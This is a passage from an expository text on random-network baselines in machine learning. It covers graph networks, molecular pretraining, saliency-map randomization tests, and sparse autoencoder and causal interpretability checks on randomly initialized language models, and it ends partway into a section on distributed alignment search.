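Random node features can still produce a good score within a single graph. Suppose the scores of A, B, C and D in the original four-paper example are replaced with the random numbers 0.3, 0.9, −0.5 and 0.1. After averaging, A and B both have 0.6, while C and D both have −0.2. A probe fitted to the labels of A and C can then label B and D correctly, because the two papers in each pair share a value. In a new graph with fresh noise, the same probe would do no better than chance. Random features can therefore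 score well more easily when the test nodes belong to the graph used for fitting, as on Cora, than when they come from unseen graphs, as on PPI.

Random node features help a network get past the Weisfeiler–Leman limit. Ryoma Sato and colleagues and Ralph Abboud and colleagues both published versions of this idea in 2021. In the example of the triangles and the hexagon, each node starts with a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and three times over, every node replaces its number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. In a triangle, a node's original number returns to it twice after three steps, once from each direction, but in the hexagon it cannot return in three steps. Multiplying each node's final number by its original one therefore gives 2 on average for the triangles and 0 for the hexagon, which gives the network a way to tell them apart.

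The drawback of random features is that nodes with identical positions in the graph get different vectors. Bui and colleagues point out that a classifier must then learn to give these vectors the same label. The noise can also fade with depth. *From Cluster Assumption to Graph Convolution* (2023) gave the members of the karate club network random features and repeatedly averaged them over neighbours. After 64 rounds, the features mainly reflected how many ties each member had, and members with the same number had nearly the same vector. Continuing to 1,024 rounds changed nothing.

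### Subnetworks of random networks

Some researchers report that networks perform well without any weight training, after a search for a good subnetwork inside a random one. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues introduced Edge-Popup, a search method for image networks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *You Can Have Better Graph Neural Networks by Not Training Weights*, adapted the idea to graphs. The search works as follows:

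1. Draw random weights *θ* and never change them.
2. Give each weight a score.
3. Set the weights with the lowest scores to zero, and run the network with those that remain.
4. Compare the predictions with the labels, adjust the scores to reduce the error, and repeat from step 3.

In symbols, the search looks for the mask *m*, a list of zeros and ones, that minimizes the loss

ℒ(*g*(*A*, *X*; *θ* ⊙ *m*), *y*)

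where *g* is the network, *A* holds the links, *X* the attributes and *y* the labels, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by its zero or one.

Huang and colleagues found subnetworks that matched fully trained networks when the random network was large enough, in some cases with 99% of the weights removed. The subnetworks had their largest advantage in deep networks. With 32 layers, the subnetwork scored 77.5% on Cora, while an ordinary trained GCN scored 21.2%. The low score reflects a failure of training at that depth, since Kipf and Welling's much shallower GCN reached 81.5%.

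These subnetworks are not random-weight baselines, because the labels determine which weights remain. Even a layer with 20 random weights has 184,756 subnetworks that keep 10 of them, so choosing one can store about 17 bits from the labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this by quoting an earlier phrase, "masking is training". A suitable control would remove the same share of weights at random.

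### Claims about molecular pretraining

Labels for molecules are scarce because each may require a laboratory experiment, so researchers hoped that pretraining on unlabelled molecules would help. *Strategies for Pre-training Graph Neural Networks* (2019) reported that combining self-supervised and supervised pretraining did not reduce performance on any of 40 tasks. *Self-Supervised Graph Transformer on Large-Scale Molecular Data* (2020) reported an average gain of 3.8% from self-supervised pretraining and took this as confirmation that its network, GROVER, had learned implicit domain knowledge.

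In *Does GNN Pretraining Help Molecular Representation?*, Sun, Dai and Yu (2022) retested several pretraining tasks against a baseline trained from scratch. The table shows gains averaged across five datasets, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Both kinds of split keep molecules with the same core structure together, but one uses a single fixed division of the data and the other varies the division between runs.

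| Pretraining task | Gain, varied splits | Gain, fixed split |
|---|---|---|
| Predict hidden atoms | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Predict an atom's surroundings | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Predict chemical groups | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Match two noisy versions of a molecule | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Predict surroundings, then labelled laboratory results | 1.6 | 1.9 |

On the varied splits, the standard deviations were between 1.2 and 1.7, so the self-supervised gains were indistinguishable from zero. Adding labelled laboratory results helped more. On the fixed split, richer hand-made chemical features raised the unpretrained network's score from 68.7 to 71.8, a larger improvement than any in the table. Sun and colleagues concluded that it was too early to call pretraining effective for molecules and warned that different experimental settings can lead to opposite conclusions.

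Wang, Kaddour and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graph Embeddings*, arguing that Sun and colleagues had used fixed pretraining settings and too few datasets. They tested nine methods on eight datasets. With frozen encoders, random weights averaged 59.6 and the pretrained networks 60.4 to 65.1. The from-scratch baseline averaged 66.2 and the fine-tuned networks 67.6 to 70.3. All nine methods therefore beat both controls on average. However, the comparison favours the pretrained networks, because Wang and colleagues pretrained 1,875 networks in total and chose each method's best settings by performance on these same tasks.

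The gain with frozen encoders averaged 12.3 points on a dataset of about 2,000 molecules and was slightly negative on one with 93,000. Counts of 24 chemical substructures, used without a graph network, also came close to the pretrained encoders, scoring up to 62.3.

Wang and colleagues then used linear probes to test what information the frozen vectors contained, the same question raised about SynFlowNet. Random networks were best at predicting how many bonds an atom has, with an error of 0.001, compared with 0.009 to 0.199 for the pretrained networks. A sum over neighbours grows with the number of neighbours, so an untrained network can pass this count on directly. The advantage disappeared when the group drew the random weights differently. For benzene rings the order reversed, with an error of 1.10 for the random network and 0.53 for the best pretrained one. Networks that detected such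 substructures better also tended to predict molecular properties better.

Later results are also mixed. *Learning the Neighborhood* (2025) compared pretraining with training from scratch on 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of a dataset of 75,099 molecules. Pretraining clearly helped when labels were few, but the two performed comparably on the full dataset. *3D Infomax improves GNNs for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) pretrained a network that takes atom positions as input, and this lowered its error on seven of eight quantum properties, in one case by 21%. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) still describes pretraining as helpful for some properties and neutral or harmful for others, and notes that a well-tuned model using hand-made descriptors is often hard to beat.

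## Saliency maps after weight randomization

A saliency map shows how much each pixel of a picture matters to a network's output. Developers of medical classifiers, for example, display one beside each prediction so that a doctor can notice when the network relied on the wrong part of an X-ray. If the map looks the same after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers, it can't be showing what the network learned. In 2018 researchers used this idea as a test and found that some popular kinds of map barely changed. Others have since explained why those maps barely change and found flaws in the test, but it is still commonly used.

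### The parameter randomization test

Let *S*(*x*) be the score that a network gives to one class, such as "dog", for a picture *x*. The simplest saliency map is the gradient:

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

A gradient saliency map has one number per pixel, the rate at which the model's score rises as that pixel gets brighter. For a model with two pixels and the score *S* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, the gradient is (3, −2). These numbers are the model's weights, so randomizing the weights would change the map.

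Gradient maps of deep networks look noisy, and researchers have proposed many alternatives. To compare them, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the parameter randomization test:

1. Compute the map for a trained network and one picture.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, recompute the map, and continue until the whole network is random.
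4. Compare each new map with the original.

The comparison of saliency maps before and after randomization used several measures of similarity. Rank correlation orders the pixels in each map by importance and compares the two orders. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small patches of the maps for brightness, contrast and pattern. Both equal 1 for identical maps and are about 0 for a map compared with pure noise.

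The table shows the results for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that the group randomized in 17 steps.

| Method | How it makes the map | After randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | As above | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up the last convolutional layer's activations, weighted by their average effect on the score | Changed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | Looked similar, but the signs changed |
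| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients between a blank picture and the real one, then multiplies by the difference | Looked similar, but the signs changed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Barely changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps | Barely changed |

Whether Grad-CAM passes the weight-randomization test depends on how similarity is measured. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" counts it among the methods that pass, but the structural similarity between its maps before and after randomization stayed about as high as for Guided Backpropagation.

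Adebayo and colleagues also trained an Inception v4 network to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map from a copy with fully random weights. A doctor who saw either map might conclude that the network had learned to examine the right bones.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the original code had kept Guided Backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomized. Using their own code, they found that the maps still stayed the same after they randomized the last layer, which determines the predicted class.

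### Comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. An edge detector would produce the same outline of a bird for any classifier, even though that outline seems a plausible explanation for the answer "bird".

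Even the plain gradient can act as an edge detector in a small convolutional network. Suppose an untrained layer computes 0.5*a* − 0.8*b* for each pair of neighbouring pixels *a* and *b*, applies a ReLU, and sums the results. For a row of pixels with brightness 4, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, only the pair at the edge gives a positive value, 0.5 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. The gradient is therefore 0.5 and −0.8 for the two pixels beside the edge and zero for the other four. In general, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active, and this pattern is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges.

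### Why some maps barely change

Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the picture. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved this for a random network with one convolutional layer and one output layer. Let *y* be a patch of the picture and *w* a filter with standard normal weights. The filter's unit is active only if *w*·*y* is positive, and the average of the active filters points in the direction of the patch:

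E[*w* · 1(*w*·*y* > 0)] = *y* / (√(2π)‖*y*‖)

Here 1(…) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guided Backpropagation adds up the active filters using only positive coefficients, so with enough filters the sum for each patch resembles that patch, and the sums together resemble the picture. The ordinary gradient uses both positive and negative coefficients, which cancel and leave noise. For colour filters three pixels wide, on the order of 1,000 filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

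Sixt and colleagues found a different cause in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the class score back through the network, and each unit divides its share among the units below according to how much they contributed. A common version counts only positive contributions.

Suppose every layer has two units. The left unit passes 60% of its share of the score to the left unit below and 40% to the right, and the right unit passes 30% to the left and 70% to the right. If the whole score starts at the left unit, the split after one layer is 60 to 40, and if it starts at the right unit, 30 to 70. After four layers, the splits are 43.3 to 56.7 and 42.5 to 57.5. The starting point now hardly affects the split, so the explanation for "cat" is nearly the same as the one for "dog".

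Sixt and colleagues proved that long products of non-negative matrices generally behave this way. They tested eight methods that modify the gradient calculation, and only DeepLIFT produced maps that depended on the later layers. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, and when they removed this interaction, its maps became insensitive to those layers too. Some newer methods have the same problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from its SplitLRP method kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized.

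In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a single explanation for the behavior of Guided Backpropagation and LRP. Both methods remove negative terms in the backward pass, which aligns the map with the picture even when the weights are random. They argue that such a map shows the information the network takes from the picture, not how important each pixel is. On this reading, insensitivity to the weights is not necessarily a fault. But a map that is the same for "cat" and "dog" still can't explain why the network predicted one rather than the other.

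### Signs and blank pixels

Integrated Gradients maps appeared not to change after weight randomization, largely because researchers compared the absolute values of the maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) made this point in *A Note About*, a reply to an earlier paper by Adebayo's group. If a pixel's importance changes from 3 to −3, its absolute value stays the same. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomization fell to zero.

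Blank pixels also inflated the correlation. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, nearly 80% of a typical picture is black, and Integrated Gradients with a black reference picture always gives black pixels zero importance. Two maps of the same picture therefore agree on most pixels whatever the weights. When Sundararajan and Taly left these pixels out, the correlation of absolute values fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. The remaining correlation arises because the method multiplies gradients by the pixel values, which are the same in both maps. Two maps made with random vectors in place of gradients had a correlation of 0.42, so about 0.4 is to be expected even when the gradients have changed completely.

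### Randomizing from the top

Randomizing the upper layers leaves the trained lower layers in place. Binder, Weber and colleagues argued in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023) that accurate maps should therefore stay somewhat similar to those from before randomization. If the lower layers do not respond to a lake in the background, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so an accurate map gives the lake no importance before or after randomization.

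Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one unit's activation is five times another's, and the next layer gives each a random normal weight. When the stronger unit's contribution is positive, the weaker unit contributes more only about 6% of the time. The parts of the picture that activate the lower layers most therefore usually dominate the new map too.

Residual connections preserve even more, because they pass on a layer's input whatever its weights are. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. The saliency map hardly changed, which was correct because the network's behaviour had hardly changed.

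The similarity measures also reward noise. Structural similarity includes the factor

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of matching patches in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that drew random dots would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

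In another test, researchers blur the regions that a map marks as most important and measure how much the class score falls. Here, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the randomization ranking. This test is also imperfect, because blurred pictures are unlike those the network trained on. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomization can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but that researchers should not rank methods by how much their maps change.

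### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test images can make trained and random maps look alike. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A good map of the trained network highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may do so too because there is nothing else to highlight. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images researchers test it on.

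They therefore built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, each picture paired an object from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group. Maps from a random network highlighted both objects. After the network was trained on the task, its gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, so both methods pass this version of the test.

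This shows that Guided Backpropagation maps can depend on training, contrary to the strongest reading of the 2018 results. But the evidence is example maps without similarity scores, and the comparison was with a fully random network. The result is compatible with the finding that these maps don't depend on the last layers. Training may have made the lower layers respond less to baboons, and a map that depends only on those layers would leave the baboon out.

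### Two repaired tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two new versions of the test. The smooth version adds slight noise to the picture 50 times and averages the resulting maps, which removes much of the noise in the maps that lowers their similarity. It also randomizes from the first layer upwards, so no trained features reach the random layers.

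Averaging made gradient-based maps look less sensitive to the weights, as Binder's argument predicts. However, the largest difference in structural similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only a small part of the differences between methods.

The efficient version drops the similarity measure. It randomizes the whole network and calculates

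(ξ(*ê*) − ξ(*e*)) / ξ(*e*)

where *e* is the original map, *ê* is the new one, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. A positive score means that the map became more complex, which Hedström and colleagues expect of a faithful method. None of the ten methods they tested was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset.

A method that always draws noise no longer does well on this score, since the noise is equally complex before and after randomization. But a histogram ignores where the values are. If a map moves all its importance from the dog to the grass while keeping the same set of values, its score is zero, as if nothing had changed. The new tests largely solve the problem of randomization order and partly solve the problem of noise. They do not address the choice of task, which the paper mentions but does not try to solve.

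### Recent uses on transformers and medical images

A 2025 review, *Unifying VXAI*, lists parameter randomization among the standard measures of whether an explanation is faithful to its model. Researchers now often use it on vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the original top-down procedure to its own transformer and found low similarity between the maps before and after randomization, though ordinary correlation gave higher values than rank correlation.

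Some recent studies have taken the criticisms into account. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares maps after full randomization and leaves out structural similarity, citing Binder and colleagues. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) also randomizes every weight, because its maps resemble the output of an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet pictures, maps from the trained and randomized networks had a correlation of 0.28, and the regions they selected overlapped by 4%.

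Other papers still draw conclusions that the top-down test can't support. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on a crop disease classifier, reports rank correlations with the original maps for 40 pictures. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a picture.

| Randomized so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
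| Next four blocks as well | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level structure in the picture determines much of its map. But the correlation fell to 0.26 once the whole network was random, even though the picture was the same in every row. The high values in the first two rows therefore more likely reflect trained features in the lower layers, as Binder's argument would suggest.

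*LAYER* (2025) tested saliency maps for a network that detects a type of low back pain. The maps' average strength dropped significantly when the researchers reinitialized the network. A drop in strength is weaker evidence than a change in pattern, because a random network may produce smaller gradients, so the map could highlight the same tissue more faintly.

### Passing the test does not make a map right

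A program could pass the test without explaining anything. It could add up a network's weights, use the total as the seed for a random-number generator, and draw noise. Randomizing the weights would then give an entirely different map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the test as necessary but not sufficient.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer to detect findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The Grad-CAM maps of both networks easily passed the weight randomization test. Randomizing only the classification head reduced the maps' average rank correlation with the originals to 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer.

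The maps nevertheless located disease poorly. On 520 findings that radiologists had outlined, the strongest point of the map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists asked to mark the same findings succeeded 88.8% of the time. A miss may mean that the network relied on the wrong part of the X-ray, so it does not prove that the map describes the network inaccurately.

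To find out whether the maps could warn doctors of mistakes, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct detections from false alarms. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the measure scored 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer at the hospital that supplied the training data. The networks' own confidence scored 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the map measure to a confidence-based detector never raised its score by more than 0.011 at the three test sites, and it made the detector worse for the convolutional network at the Vietnamese site. There, maps concentrated on the chest more often accompanied correct detections, while at the training hospital they slightly more often accompanied false alarms at a given level of confidence.

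## Sparse autoencoders and circuit methods on random networks

Researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search to study which concepts a network's activations stand for and which algorithm it runs. These tools search through a huge number of candidate explanations, so they could find a convincing one even in a random network. Automatic scores for the features found by sparse autoencoders barely distinguish trained language models from random ones. Distributed alignment search, a causal method, distinguishes them better, as long as researchers limit its flexibility.

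### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than its vectors have numbers, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It converts an activation vector *h* into a much longer vector *z* and then rebuilds the original:

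*z* = σ(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

The SAE's own encoder, made up of the matrix *E*, the numbers *b* and the function σ, determines how active each feature is and leaves most at zero. Each column of the decoder matrix *D* is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimize

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the SAE has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and it also equals 5 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but their penalties are 7λ and 5λ, so training favours the one with a single feature. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features for each activation.

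An SAE can have 100,000 features or more, so researchers usually get a language model to interpret them:

1. Collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly.
2. Ask a language model for a short explanation of what they have in common.
3. Give a language model the explanation and some passages with certain tokens marked, and ask it in which passages the marked tokens really activated the feature.
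4. Score its answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A high average score suggests that the features are readable, but it isn't evidence that training produced them. Researchers can test whether the features depend on what the language model learned by randomizing the model and training a new SAE on its activations. To test whether the features depend on what the SAE learned, they can keep the trained language model and randomize part of the SAE.

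### SAEs on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained TopK SAEs on activations from many layers. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation vector had numbers, with 32 active at a time. The group compared five versions of each model:

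- the trained model
- the step-0 checkpoint
- a re-randomized model, in which each weight matrix kept the mean and variance of its trained counterpart
- a re-randomized model that kept its trained token vectors
- a noise control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of a token's vector every time the token appeared.

They drew 100 features from each SAE and scored them with Llama-3.1-70B. In many settings the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control scored much lower. Unlike the random models, the noise control has no consistent vector for each token. High scores therefore seem to require consistent token vectors, but not a trained model.

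Reconstruction results were similar, with the random models closer to the trained one than to the noise control. Heap and colleagues got similar results with larger and smaller SAEs and with ten times as much data. They also trained very small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many features as the activation vector has entries and four features active at a time. These reconstructed the activations much worse, but their automatic scores stayed about the same. The scores are therefore a poor measure of both SAE quality and whether the model was trained.

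### Single-token features

Many features from random models respond to just one token. In layer 20 of a re-randomized Pythia-6.9B, one feature was active on "Stark" in passages about the town of Starkville, a lighting company and the film character Tony Stark. In the step-0 checkpoint, another was active on "trainers", meaning either people or running shoes. Such features are easy to score because a language model only has to look for the token. By contrast, a feature in layer 8 of the trained model was active on "Development" in its three strongest passages, always after "Economic", which suggests that it depends on context.

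To measure this difference, Heap's group calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens:

*H* = −Σₜ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in the passages that activate the feature most strongly. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 2 bits. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random models it was usually lower and did not rise this way.

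The noise control's features had consistently high entropy and poor scores, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. In Pythia-6.9B, the random models' features generally became harder to explain as their entropy rose. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and high scores. An average over 100 features obscures such features, especially if simple ones outnumber them.

Random layers can preserve single-token features for a simple reason. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse combination of directions, *h* = *Dz*. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

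*Wh* = (*WD*)*z*

The output combines new directions, but *z* is unchanged and therefore just as sparse. A random network might also add sparsity. Heap's group passed word vectors through a random two-layer network and found that the outputs were easier to describe with a few features than the inputs. The same happened with random noise as input. They leave open whether preserving sparsity or adding it matters more in language models.

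Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and on a copy with random weights. The random copy also gave many single-token features, such as "span" and "file", but the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. They concluded that training had created a richer structure than the tokens alone. In 2024 Karvonen, Wright and colleagues tested SAEs on chess networks, using the positions of the pieces as the right answer, and found that they did better on trained networks than on random ones. These studies read the features closely or checked them against the board, whereas Heap's group averaged automatic scores. That difference in method probably explains more of the disagreement than the choice of network does, because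 Heap's group also found a difference between trained and random models once they measured entropy.

Defenders of SAEs argue that an SAE is correct to find single-token features if a random layer's activations mostly contain token identity. They attribute the problem to how researchers interpret the scores, not to the SAE.

The first version of the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The version at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, concludes only that high average scores are not enough to show that SAEs find meaningful features in trained models. It no longer concludes that SAEs fail to find them. It recommends random baselines as a routine check, along with measures of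 how abstract the features are.

### Randomizing the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the SAE. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- In a frozen decoder, the features' directions are random and never change, so the SAE learns only when to use them.
- In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can turn during training, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.
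- In a frozen encoder, random weights fix what each feature responds to, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the directions.

Most of the experiments applied sparse autoencoders with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at a time, to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. In the probing test, researchers choose the single feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and fit a probe on that feature alone. In the editing test, they replace some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken in Paris.

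The table shows average results over three seeds for one SAE design, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features over a batch of activations.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability, probing and editing is too strong, although many of the gaps are small. The baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, trained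 SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The frozen SAEs' high probing scores are partly luck, since one of 73,728 random features is likely to correlate with almost any concept.

Some of the ties between trained and frozen SAEs on editing are uninformative. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the frozen ones 0.48 to 0.52, so neither did much better than no edit. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. Layer 12 of Gemma is a better test, and there the fully frozen baselines scored well below the trained SAE.

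The soft-frozen decoder, which does best on interpretability and editing, also has more room to learn than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start *r*, so it can be 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*, where *u* is any learned direction at right angles to *r*. Its similarity with *u* is then 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn directions that are noisy but far from random, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its directions coming within the 0.8 limit of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. At the strictest limit they tried, 0.95, the similarity with *u* could still reach 0.31, and the SAE scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing.

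These baselines all use the language model's trained activations, so they don't test what the language model learned. One frozen SAE had a feature for expressions about future deadlines, and the language model may well have learned that concept even though the SAE's directions are random.

### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov's group also made artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them to make each example. They trained four SAE designs with 3,200 features each and counted how many true directions each design recovered.

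When every true feature was equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so recovery was possible.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 1 in 16 examples and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well without finding the rest.

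TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where frozen versions of TopK remained competitive with the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its success was an artifact of the simplified data. The advantage may also exist on Gemma but go undetected, since they argue that the tests used there are weak. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike concepts in real text.

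### Later studies with random controls

Several studies from 2026 ran similar controls, and trained SAEs usually did better than the random baselines. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a frozen random decoder as a routine baseline for two models that turn satellite data into vectors, AlphaEarth and Tessera. With 16 active features, trained SAEs left 8.4% of the variance in Tessera unexplained, while the frozen decoder left 47%. The frozen decoder still did slightly better than 16 principal components, because a different 16 of its 1,024 random directions could be used for each vector. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) likewise found that trained SAEs reconstructed an image model's activations better, and with fewer features, than SAEs with random decoders.

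These results do not contradict those of Korznikov's group, which also found a clear gap in reconstruction. A practical task is a stronger test. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE features to match corresponding items in collections such as knowledge graphs and libraries of formal mathematics. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width and nearly the same number of active features did not reproduce the results. The researchers had written down beforehand what share of the tests the trained SAE would have to win.

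Trained directions can also be useful even when inaccurate. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used a trained TopK decoder as the starting point for a slower method of finding features in artificial data. The initial match with the true features (maximum 1) was 0.87 with the trained decoder and 0.30 with a random one. The random start caught up after about 50 rounds.

A method can beat a random control and still do worse than a simpler method. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested whether directions from 15 SAEs could reproduce a known effect inside a model of astronomical images. All 15 did better than a random direction of the same length, but 13 did worse than a direction found by subtracting the average activation in one condition from that in another. Changing only the SAE's seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage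 points.

Another approach is to retrain the SAE and check which features return. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. They counted a feature as returning if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature returned in about 75% of the other SAEs. Features that nearly always returned accounted for most of the reconstruction and had better automatic scores. Features that almost never returned were more likely to respond to surface patterns, and 38.9% of their explanations mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for the stable features.

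To explain their soft-frozen baseline, Korznikov and colleagues suggested that SAEs may get good scores through small adjustments to their random starting directions, since they noticed that the directions stay close to those starting points early in training. But if every direction in two SAEs kept a similarity of 0.8 with its own random start, two directions that had both turned towards the same feature would typically have a similarity of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, too low to count as a match. This result therefore implies that most directions moved further than that, at least in GPT-2. Stability doesn't show that the features come from the language model's training, though, because SAEs might recover the token vectors of a random model just as reliably.

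### Distributed alignment search

A feature can be readable from a network's activations without the network using it. Causal methods test whether the network uses it by changing activations and observing the output. For example, the text "Ann and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to" should continue with "Ann". One hypothesis is that the network has an internal variable for whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other person. To test this, researchers run the network on another text in which the first person named is the giver, copy the part of the activations that supposedly holds the variable, and paste it into the run on the original text. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change to "Ben". This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange accuracy.

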